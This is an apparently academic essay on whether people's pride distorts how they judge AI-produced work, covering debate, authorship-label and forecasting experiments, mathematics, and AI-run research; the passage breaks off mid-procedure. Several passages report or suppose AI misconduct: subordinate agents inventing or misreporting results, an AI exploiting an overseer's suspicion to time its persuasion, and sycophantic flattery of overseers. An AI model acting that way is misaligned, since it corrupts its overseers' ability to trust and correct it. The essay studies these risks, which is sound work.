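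AI judges can also resist correction, although they presumably have no pride to protect. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general beliefs, its accuracy on the specific questions fell from 13% before debate to 8% after. The model may partly have been following instructions to keep its assigned view, but the result shows that resistance to correction is not enough to establish wounded pride.

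Neither study was a strong test of either threat. Participants were anonymous, nobody told them that the AI systems had outperformed them, and few had reputations that depended on knowing about supersonic aircraft. An expert judging a debate in her own field might discount both sides more heavily, as some experts do with other advice, either out of pride or because she knows more.

Researchers could separate ego defence from prior belief by varying whose answer judges reconsider. Judges would record an answer and their confidence in it, then read the same debate. Half would decide whether to change their own answer, and the rest whether to change a stranger's identical answer. Both groups would have the same prior beliefs on average, so if judges were less likely to change their own answer than the stranger's, ego defence would be a likely reason. To test for status threat, a third group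 could reconsider their own answers knowing that colleagues would see any change.

Researchers should also ask judges how threatened they felt and have them estimate the probability of each answer after every statement. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinions during a debate to check whether they are settling on an answer. Researchers could also use these estimates to see whether a judge discounted both AI systems or only the one that contradicted her. Discounting only that system would not be enough to establish ego defence, because people can misread evidence against a belief without feeling that their competence is at stake. Researchers would still need the comparison with the stranger's answer.

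### Panels of judges

Using several judges might correct for one who is too attached to her first opinion. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote or giving better judges more weight. Carro and colleagues tried both by sorting 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three after the experiment and combining their answers. With simple majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any method for human judges. Both gains were statistically significant, but after the debate the weighted vote was right in only two more of the 72 groups than the simple vote, which is weak evidence that the weighting helped.

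Voting also helps only if the judges are right more often than not. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote will be right about 78% of the time. If each is right only 44% of the time, the majority will be right about 41% of the time, which is worse than one judge alone. The 70% and 44% figures are roughly the accuracies of the two belief groups after debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Voting groups in which most members began with the true general belief reached 83% accuracy by simple majority, while those in which most began with the false one reached 42%.

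In another condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. By then, their average confidence had risen from 66 to 71. Only 13 people changed their answer during the discussion, seven of them from right to wrong. The rest may have been reluctant to back down in front of others, or they may have heard nothing new.

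These voters worked separately and had no reputation in the group to protect. On a panel of colleagues, a judge might overstate her confidence to look competent or refuse to change an answer that the others had seen. A confidence-weighted vote would then give the most defensive judge extra influence. Choosing judges for their expertise may not solve this because, as Irving and Askell note, knowing a subject and judging arguments well may be different skills. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that presentation unrelated to the truth shifted judges' verdicts, and that self-reported expertise did not protect against this.

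## Expert review of research done by or with AI

A researcher who reviews an AI-written paper in her own field has more at stake than the anonymous judges in the debate experiments. The paper may answer a question she has worked on for months, and if it is good, her own results may look less impressive. Some experts already discount advice heavily, so we might expect them to review such papers harshly. Researchers can test this much as they tested reactions to advice, by showing people the same text under different authors' names.

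### The same text under different names

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles and asked 556 people which version matched the style better. Some people saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels and others saw swapped labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

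| Labels shown | People who chose the AI passage | AI models' choices of the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages. Correct labels removed that preference and swapped labels strengthened it, a total shift of 13.7 percentage points. But the human label also named Queneau, so some people may have favoured a famous author over an unknown one. Haverals and Martin repeated the task with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only AI models judged the passages.

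People had to choose between two passages, so we can't tell whether they penalized the AI or favored the human. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving each participant only one label, or none. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional.

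| Stated author | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| None given | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

People judged comments labelled as AI-written much as they judged comments with no label. The human label changed their ratings by making them lenient towards bad reasoning. Comments without a fallacy got similar ratings under every label, so people who believed they were reading a human's words were worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. They also spent about three minutes less on the task. An experiment with only the "AI" and "human" labels would have found an apparent AI penalty of 0.8 points.

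In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) paid people with relevant expertise to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference, and other experts to accept or reject the results. Researchers had written some of the original abstracts and an AI had written the others, but only half of the editors knew which were which. Editors who did not know the source changed the human-written abstracts more than the AI-written ones. Editors who knew the source changed the human-written abstracts less than the other group did, but knowing made little difference to how they edited the AI-written ones.

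The expert reviewers in that experiment never learned who had written the originals, and they found the two kinds of abstract about equally acceptable. The experiment did not test how they would have responded to an AI label. Hazra and colleagues cite a German study by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators of thesis texts favoured the version labelled as human-written, even when the label was false.

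There is even less evidence for whole papers. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, know of no experiment that has changed only a paper's statement about AI use and measured how human reviewers responded. They describe two studies that come close. In the first, machine-learning experts rated three versions of an abstract: one written by people, one generated by a language model and one edited by a language model. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, and most often chose the edited version. The second study analysed real peer reviews. Human reviewers gave lower scores to weak papers that contained detectable AI text than to other weak papers, but strong papers showed no such difference. The AI text was not randomly assigned, so some weak papers may have scored lower because their authors used AI carelessly.

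### AI judges mark down AI work too

AI models also penalize AI work, which is evidence against wounded pride as the cause of the penalty, assuming the models have no pride. The 13 models in the style experiment shifted their choices by 34.3 points, two and a half times as much as people did. Haverals and Martin then had 14 models judge passages written by all 14 and found a shift of 25.8 points.

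Leysen and colleagues tested AI judges on 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference that requires authors to state how they used AI. They rewrote only that statement. Some versions stated that the authors had used no AI, and others that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the analysis. In the rest, an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review, or an AI had done everything. Six AI reviewers then rated the papers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Five were language models, which gave a rating either alone or after writing a review. The sixth, Jev, picks from fixed answers and does not write reviews.

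| AI reviewer | Agent ran experiments, rating alone | Agent ran experiments, review first | AI did everything, rating alone | AI did everything, review first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | | −2.42 | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
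| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

The figures are changes from the rating of the same paper with a "no AI" statement. Every reviewer gave papers lower ratings when the statement said an AI had done everything. Only Jev, Sonnet and Argon clearly did so for the agent statement, and none did for ordinary assistance. Even small penalties can change decisions near the cut-off. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers. Switching one accepted paper to the agent statement raised its chance of rejection by 18 percentage points with Sonnet's ratings and 16 with Argon's, compared with a second review alone (both without a written review).

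AI judges also penalise AI authorship, so the penalty alone is not evidence of wounded pride. But AI models are an imperfect control, because they learn from human writing and ratings. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a human prejudice against artificial creativity. If some of that prejudice began as pride, the models could reproduce it without feeling any pride. The bias also depends on the task. The three AI models that Nahar and colleagues tested rated a comment's logic similarly regardless of who had supposedly written it.

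A penalty can also be reasonable. Leysen and colleagues argue that reviewers who doubt AI-run experiments should examine the code and data more closely, not lower the score. That is good advice for reviewers who have the time. A reviewer who can't rerun the experiments has to rely partly on what she knows about how they were done. If AI agents make more hidden mistakes than people do, a statement that AI ran the experiments is relevant evidence, and her judgment is distorted only if she lowers the score by more than that evidence justifies.

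To test whether pride contributes to the penalty, researchers would have to check whether the penalty grows with what the reviewer stands to lose. Mathematicians in 2026 had a great deal to lose, far more than people reading about a bus passenger.

### Mathematics in 2026

In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July with an equation short enough for a tweet. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Four weeks later it released more than 700 further results. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the Navier–Stokes work, who compared the moment to Garry Kasparov's defeat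 by the chess computer Deep Blue.

Mathematicians can settle whether such results are correct without trusting the AI or one another. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another polynomial map if a certain determinant of the map is a constant other than zero. A computer can check a counterexample by multiplying out the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to reverse. For longer arguments, mathematicians use proof checkers, programs that test every step of a proof written in a formal language. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

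A mathematician who felt humiliated by an AI could therefore refuse to read or admire its proof, but she could not keep calling a checked proof wrong for long. The most prominent critics have not tried to. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. According to Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, so do the 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society who called for an AI "emergency" in an open letter. Both groups are acknowledging AI's ability, not belittling it as a rival. Terence Tao had also been publicly optimistic about AI for years.

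The medallists object instead that solving problems is a means to understanding, and that companies which mass-produce solutions as a benchmark could damage the process by which mathematicians turn a proof into ideas others can use. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding is needed for practical reasons, because people who lack it cannot work out which questions they need answered. They therefore can't just get answers from a machine and leave the reasons to it.

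Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts. He argues that standards of understanding have always changed. For example, mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof runs to thousands of pages and no individual can fully absorb it. A community might come to understand AI proofs collectively too. This is a fair point about what is possible, but he assumes that people will still be willing to interpret the proofs. The medallists doubt that they will be if nobody leaves time for this work or rewards it.

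The objection about credit is more concrete. The medallists complain that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or citations of the earlier work the solutions depend on. Anyone can check whether a paper cites that work, and omitting it is a fault even if the theorem is true and the person complaining is jealous.

The Fields medallists point out that supervisors often choose problems to develop a student's skills, not because anyone needs the answer. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives an example. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started with the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. He did not come close to a proof, but he understood difference sequences much better when he met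 them later. Whether students will learn less if an AI can do their practice problems is an empirical question, and it is too early to answer it.

### Principle or sour grapes

A sceptic might say that mathematicians decided proofs were never the point just when machines became better at them. People sometimes care less about a skill after being beaten at it, as the German students did after the memory task.

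Zibrowius (2026), himself a mathematician, comes close to making this charge in *Disgusted by AI?*. He argues that mathematicians have always valued being first above all, rewarding new theorems with jobs and grants but clear explanations of old ones with applause. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, lists credit for discovery among the field's values. Zibrowius describes an eminent colleague who worked through the summer holidays to publish a construction from an AI model, for fear that someone else would ask the model the same question. He thinks AI companies have taken this culture to its extreme and that mathematicians dislike the result.

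But mathematicians emphasized understanding before AI threatened their status. In an essay 25 years ago, Gowers distinguished mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand from those who understand in order to solve problems. He puts himself closer to the second group, and refused to sign the declaration partly because it treats the first group's attitude as the right one. His research group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. He says plainly that language models can prove theorems, even though he writes that their success has removed one of the main reasons for his group's work.

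Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, defends a change of values even if AI prompted it. He writes that if somebody discovered at noon how to make gold and its price collapsed by dinner, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts. Proofs were a useful sign of insight partly because they were hard to get, so it makes sense to reward them less once they are easy to get.

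People can change their values out of wounded pride, as a sensible response to new circumstances, or for both reasons. Nguyen's example suggests a way to tell which, by comparing how mathematicians treat equally opaque proofs from an AI and from a respected colleague. They are reacting to the author if they demand an explanation only from the AI, and defending a principle if they object to both proofs.

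### What early-career mathematicians fear

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. Most of them lack the job security of the Fields medallists. Of the 266 who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay over the previous couple of months.

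Many comments are about money and jobs. Respondents predict that universities will hire fewer mathematicians or expect dozens of AI-assisted papers from each applicant. One foresees a "class struggle" between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't. Others describe something closer to ego threat. One worries that an AI could now quickly reproduce papers that took countless hours, and that this makes them less valuable. Another has written up AI-discovered proofs that are good for a CV, but is "not proud of them". A third describes a visiting student who heard about a lab's unfinished problem and then sent the lab's leader an AI-generated proof.

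The survey's respondents feel threatened, but that does not mean they judge AI proofs badly. The survey did not ask anyone to evaluate a proof, and the respondent who worries about papers losing value also uses AI to prove technical lemmas "more than I would like". Brandenberger et al. also warn that the survey was not rigorous. They distributed it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 700 results.

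Mathematics would be unusually well suited to measuring the effect of threat on judgment, because proof checkers can verify whether a proof is correct. Researchers could give mathematicians short proofs in their own specialities, half of them with a planted error, and vary whether the stated author was an AI or a colleague. For each label, they could then calculate how well the mathematicians told correct proofs from flawed ones (discrimination) and how inclined they were to call any proof flawed (response bias). They could separately ask whether each proof deserved publication, since a lower rating for the AI might reflect a view about understanding or credit rather than a mistake about correctness.

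### Research that no program can check

Most research has no equivalent of a proof checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for researchers who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made it public. The team gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's research question, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and six days. Those researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

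One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike its training data. The agents searched the literature, fixed broken equipment and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But the reviewers gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

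The reviewers had reasons to be harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so the comparison would have been unflattering if the agent had done well in six days. They were also co-authors of the evaluation, and one member of the team that ran it was a co-author of one of the competing papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of that team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, a view that the agents' failure supports.

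Even so, anyone can see many of the faults. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. In the second study, the agent tried a few signals for detecting unfamiliar data, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the study, called this "a huge leap". It would be a bad inference from a human researcher too. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper made the same criticism, and the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance across many rounds of revision.

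The human reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, praised the literature reviews, and gave the paper on personas 3 out of 4 for originality. Reviewers determined to belittle a rival would probably have been less generous.

The AI reviews are weaker support than they first appear. Both papers were bad, so the AI reviewers may have recognised poor work or may simply reject everything, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. They were also milder than the human experts and mostly returned a "weak reject", while a separate reviewing tool from Stanford recommended accepting early drafts. The experts may have been harsher because they knew the subject better or because they were biased. AI reviewers can also penalise AI authorship, so their agreement with people does not rule out a shared prejudice.

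The penalties that Leysen and colleagues measured give a rough idea of how much a label could have mattered. Turning a "weak accept" into a "reject" takes a drop of two levels on a six-level scale. For work labeled as done entirely by an AI, most of the AI reviewers' penalties were about a quarter of a level or less, but Flash's was just over two levels when it gave a rating without writing a review. Only an extreme penalty like that could explain the verdicts on the agents' papers. Nobody knows how large a penalty human experts with a competing paper would apply.

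Blind reviewers have accepted AI-written papers. In 2025, one of three manuscripts from the AI Scientist-v2 system passed the acceptance threshold for a workshop, and a major language-processing conference accepted a paper from another system, Zochi, though people helped to prepare it. These acceptances do not show that the original authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study were unfair, because the systems, questions and standards were different, and a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes.

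### How to tell a sound rejection from a biased one

Removing the authors' names would be an obvious start, but it would not show why a reviewer who knew about the AI had rejected a paper. To find out, researchers would need at least two comparisons that Kirgis and colleagues did not make. First, they could give the same question to another human team and ask the original authors to review both papers. If the original authors judged the human team's paper as harshly as the AI's, they would be reacting to any competitor, or to any approach other than their own. Second, researchers could ask equally qualified experts who had no competing paper to review the AI's work.

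If only the original authors were harsh towards the AI, the cause could be threat or greater knowledge, since people who have spent months on a question know which mistakes are likely. Planting errors in some of the papers could help distinguish these explanations. Better knowledge should help the original authors tell sound papers from flawed ones, while threat should make them reject more of both.

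Such an experiment would take a lot of expert time. Suppose reviewers accept 30% of papers they believe to be human work, and an AI label reduces this to 20%. Researchers would need about 290 reviews under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The reviews for Kirgis and colleagues took experts days, so the study covered only two papers. Short reports with one planted error each would be more practical, although a reviewer might feel less threatened by a two-page report than by a paper that rivals a year of her own work.

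Researchers could also test the verdicts against something other than a second opinion by waiting to see whether other people can reproduce the results of accepted and rejected papers. This would work poorly for papers like the two by the agents, whose main fault was that the experiments could not support their conclusions even if the measurements were right.

### When AI does safety research

The paper on personas offers an early look at AI systems doing research on how to control AI systems. An agent might report that a training method makes a model honest, or that a monitoring tool catches most attempts at deception. No program can verify such claims the way a proof checker verifies a theorem. Reviewers who reject sound work deprive developers of useful protection, and reviewers who accept flawed work may lead developers to believe a dangerous system is safe and release it.

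Pride could affect these reviews for reasons that have little to do with who did the research. Suppose an agent finds that a safety team's monitoring tool doesn't work, and the team has to review the finding. The team's reputation depends on the tool, so its members have a motive to find fault with the study, but they also know the tool better than anyone else. The experiments on labels didn't test this case, because none of them gave readers a stake in the conclusion.

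Suspicion of the author is also easier to justify in safety research than in mathematics. A checked proof is equally good whether or not its author is honest, but a safety study depends on choices that reviewers may never see, such as which tests the agent ran and which results it left out. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their main agents had hidden or distorted results, but they did find five cases in which subordinate agents had invented or misreported results, all of which the main agent caught. If an AI is studying a model like itself, reviewers have another reason to ask whether it is biased toward a particular answer.

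Reviewers may more often make the opposite error and be too lenient towards AI work. People in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were as lenient towards fallacies from a "human with AI assistance" as towards those from a human alone. Authors who expect a penalty for using an AI agent have a reason to call it an assistant, and Leysen and colleagues found that most real statements about AI use already describe it as "helping" or "assisting", words that fit almost any division of labour. A safety study that an agent planned, ran and wrote could then reach reviewers under a researcher's name and receive the more lenient review that people seem to give one another.

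## Measures that reduce the bias, and what they cost

### Hiding the source

If reviewers go easier on work they think a person wrote, the simplest remedy is to hide the source until they have recorded a verdict. This addresses the bias whether it comes from status threat, prejudice against machines or goodwill towards people. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, hiding the human label would have helped people tell fallacious arguments from sound ones, because that label made them lenient towards fallacies, while hiding the AI label would have changed little.

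In Hazra and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each abstract treated both kinds alike. Their decisions correlated instead with how heavily the editors had revised the text. But the experiment had no comparison group of reviewers who knew the source, so it can't show that blinding made reviewers fairer.

Blinding also withholds evidence that a reviewer of a safety study may need. An organisation can avoid most of this problem by revealing the source after the reviewer has recorded a verdict, then letting her revise it with a written reason. Blinding can't help a rater who knows that every answer she sees comes from an AI, or a team whose own tool the study criticises.

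### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An overseer who writes down her own judgment before seeing the AI's can't simply adopt the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked participants to judge defendants and showed them support from a supposed AI either before or after they gave their own judgment. Incorrect support distorted participants' judgments, particularly when they saw it before giving their own.

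The same influence is useful when the advice is good. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw a statistical model's forecast before making their own differed from it by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who forecast without seeing it. The second group also made larger errors, because the model was better than they were. Judging first therefore seems to keep people's judgments further from the AI's answer, but neither study shows that it helps them tell good answers from bad ones.

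Having a reviewer record her judgment before she sees the AI's answer may entrench a mistake, because she then has an answer to defend. Keeping that judgment private means she has no audience to defend it to, though she may still anchor on it. The record is worth having even so, because researchers need it to measure how much she relies on the AI.

### Letting people adjust the answer

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily when they can change its output. Participants forecast students' percentile scores on a maths test, using either their own forecasts or those of a model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with forecasts of hourly bicycle rentals.

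| Experiment | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) |
| Test scores, online | 47% | 71% (by up to 10), 71% (by up to 5), 68% (by up to 2) |
| Bicycle rentals, online | 51% | 74% (by up to 50 bicycles) |

How much control people had hardly mattered. People also preferred an earlier participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the wish for control is not specific to machines. Leaving part of the work to the user might reduce ego threat, but these experiments did not measure it. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that people dislike committing to errors they know will come.

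Letting people adjust the model's forecasts improved accuracy mainly because more people chose to use the model. In the bicycle experiment, the average error fell from 128 bicycles to 110 with limited adjustment and 100 with unlimited adjustment, while the model's own average error was about 80. Still, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and all but one of them had access to its forecasts. Showing people how the model worked did not make them significantly more likely to choose it.

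In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 participants choose between forecasts from an algorithm and forecasts from another person who was equally accurate. Participants never learned how accurate individual forecasts had been. Letting them adjust the forecasts raised the share who chose the algorithm from 66% to 73%. But they were less likely to adjust the forecasts with the largest errors, and when they did, they tended to change them by less. The option to adjust made people more willing to use the algorithm, but it did not give them the ability an overseer needs to tell which forecasts most need correcting.

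Allowing an overseer to make only small adjustments also gives little protection from a serious mistake. If software estimates a child's skeletal age from the wrong patient's X-ray, a radiologist who can change the result by only two months feels in control but can't prevent the error. She needs to be able to reject the estimate.

### Self-affirmation before advice

Self-affirmation acts directly on ego threat. In theory, people who have just reflected on something they value about themselves have less need to defend their self-image and can consider unwelcome information more fairly.

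*Study* (Moone, 2026), a University of Illinois news article, describes two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Some wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. They then worked through an audit case with high-quality advice based partly on an AI system. Those who had written about a weakness discounted the advice heavily, while those who had written about their strengths discounted it less. The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute. The researchers concluded that many auditors may already feel inadequate in a workplace that prizes AI skills.

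This is unusually good evidence that ego threat can distort how people use advice. Writing about one's own strengths provides no information about an AI's accuracy, so doubts about immature technology do not explain the difference. Ordinary overconfidence would have produced the opposite result, since more confident people usually take less advice. Yamoah (2026), one of the researchers, attributes the result to a threat to professional identity.

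However, the threat was the auditors' own lack of AI skills, not an AI that audited better than they did, and the advice came from human specialists who used AI. According to *Coping with changing skill requirements*, a working paper on the research, auditors who had not affirmed themselves belittled the competence of specialists who relied more on AI. They may have been reacting to colleagues with newer skills as much as to the technology. Because the advice was good, the results can't show whether affirmed auditors would also accept bad advice more readily.

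An older experiment suggests that making people less defensive does not necessarily improve their decisions. In *Are Users Threatened by Credibility Assessment Systems?*, Elkins, Dunbar and colleagues (2013) studied 178 professionals from the American Polygraph Association and Frontex, the European Union's border agency. The participants judged whether someone was lying, and an expert system immediately contradicted them. Those who had affirmed themselves beforehand were more objective about the system but no more accurate.

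Self-affirmation takes a few minutes, but it may fail where the threat is greatest. *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs*, a paper on public service announcements, cites research showing that self-affirmation doesn't work if the strength people affirm matters less to them than the one under threat. An auditor who feels behind on AI can affirm her skill at auditing, but a radiologist whose software reads X-rays better than she does may have no professional strength that matters more to her than reading X-rays.

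### Feedback and pay

Showing people how accurate they are is a different remedy, aimed at overconfidence. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, had 288 students forecast share prices with advice from an algorithm. All knew its average error, which was 4.9% for a better algorithm and 18.4% for a worse one. Some first practised on ten shares and learned that their own error was about 8%. Others also saw the algorithm's practice results beside their own. The table shows the average weight each group gave the advice.

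| Feedback | Better algorithm, choose one forecast | Better algorithm, adjust freely | Worse algorithm, choose one forecast | Worse algorithm, adjust freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Own results | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Own and algorithm's results | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Without feedback, people who could adjust freely relied on the two algorithms about equally. Feedback made them far better at telling which algorithm deserved weight, although they still gave too much weight to the worse one, which they would have done better to ignore. But this shows only that feedback helped people distinguish between advisers, and an overseer who works with one AI needs to distinguish its good outputs from its bad ones.

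Feedback also lowered reliance on the better algorithm, and the drop was significant when people had to choose one forecast. This may be because people who had not practised expected to forecast worse than they really would, and so relied on the algorithm more. Hurt pride at learning that the algorithm was more accurate seems a less likely explanation, because the drop was, if anything, smaller among people who saw its results beside their own, when the comparison should have hurt most. The lower reliance did not make final forecasts significantly worse.

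The main drawback of feedback is that somebody has to know the right answers. Paying for accuracy has the same requirement, and it affects effort more than threat. The test-score and bicycle experiments both paid for accuracy, yet 68% of people in the laboratory and 49% in the bicycle experiment turned down a model they couldn't change. Pay did improve accuracy in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, but the AI there was almost always wrong, so rejecting its answers more often would have helped even without better judgment. An employer who pays reviewers only for the errors they catch may find that they reject more correct answers too.

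### Responding to how much a person trusts the AI

Most of these measures push everyone in the same direction, although one reviewer may reject too much and another too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to correct both errors. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants answered, saw an AI's advice, answered again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was low, doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% otherwise.

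Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI give reasons for its answer when a user's trust was below 5 and, when trust was above 8, give reasons the answer might be wrong. In a test with a real language model and 30 people in each group, under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%.

They also added the two error rates together, which helps to show whether discrimination improved. With $H$ and $F$ again as the shares of correct and wrong advice that people accept, the total is

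$$(1 - H) + F = 1 - (H - F).$$

Someone who accepts correct and wrong advice equally often has a total of 100%, however much advice she accepts. At high and low trust combined, the total fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, so the gap between the acceptance rates for correct advice ($H$) and wrong advice ($F$) widened from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. A change of that size suggests that people were better at telling good advice from bad, and weren't just accepting more or less of it.

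In the main experiments, explanations helped less when the AI gave them every time, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message saying the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance when trust was low.

The method depends on people reporting their trust honestly, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer it reliably from behaviour. It also assumes that people distrust an AI because they lack reasons to trust it. If a reviewer distrusts an AI because it has outperformed her, more arguments from the same AI could increase her distrust. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, propose fitting the help to a person's expertise instead, but they tested only whether language models changed their behaviour, not whether people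 judged better. Either method would be risky if the AI under review controlled it, because the AI could use signs of its overseer's suspicion to decide when to be persuasive.

### An AI that flatters its overseer

If being outperformed makes people defensive, a developer might be tempted to build an AI that praises its overseer and defers to her opinions. The overseer would probably reject less of its work, but her judgment could get worse.

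*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed how this can happen with personal advice. The 11 AI models it tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined being someone whom online commenters had judged to be in the wrong, and read an AI reply that sided with either that person or the commenters. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that was either sycophantic or not.

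| Sycophantic AI compared with the other AI (scales of 1–7) | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who measured only satisfaction or trust would have counted the sycophancy as an improvement, and training on those ratings would have made the AI even more sycophantic.

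Quarrels between friends are a long way from technical oversight, but flattery would do clear damage there too. Suppose a reviewer is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and an honest AI, making independent errors, is right about 90%. When they agree, the probability that both are right is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 0.95.$$

If the AI always agrees with the overseer, its agreement gives her no information, and she is still right only 70% of the time. If she mistakes that agreement for an honest second opinion, she will be 95% confident.

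An AI can be courteous without being sycophantic. The effects Cheng and colleagues found held across writing styles, which suggests that the endorsement rather than the tone caused the harm. An organisation can also make an AI less threatening without changing its conclusions, for instance by assuring reviewers that their rank is safe or by having the AI comment less often.

### Auditing an AI's research result

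Suppose an AI agent reports that a new monitoring tool catches 95% of a language model's deceptive answers. The specialist reviewing the report built the tool that the new one would replace, so she has both useful knowledge and a motive to find fault. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but it combines measures that address different causes of error.

1. A coordinator collects 40 short research reports in her field, with their code and data. Twenty are sound and 20 contain a planted error. The errors should resemble those that AI agents really make, such as a conclusion that the experiments can't support. The coordinator mixes in a short version of the agent's report.
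2. Before reading each report's results, the specialist privately records how likely she thinks its claim is and what evidence would convince her.
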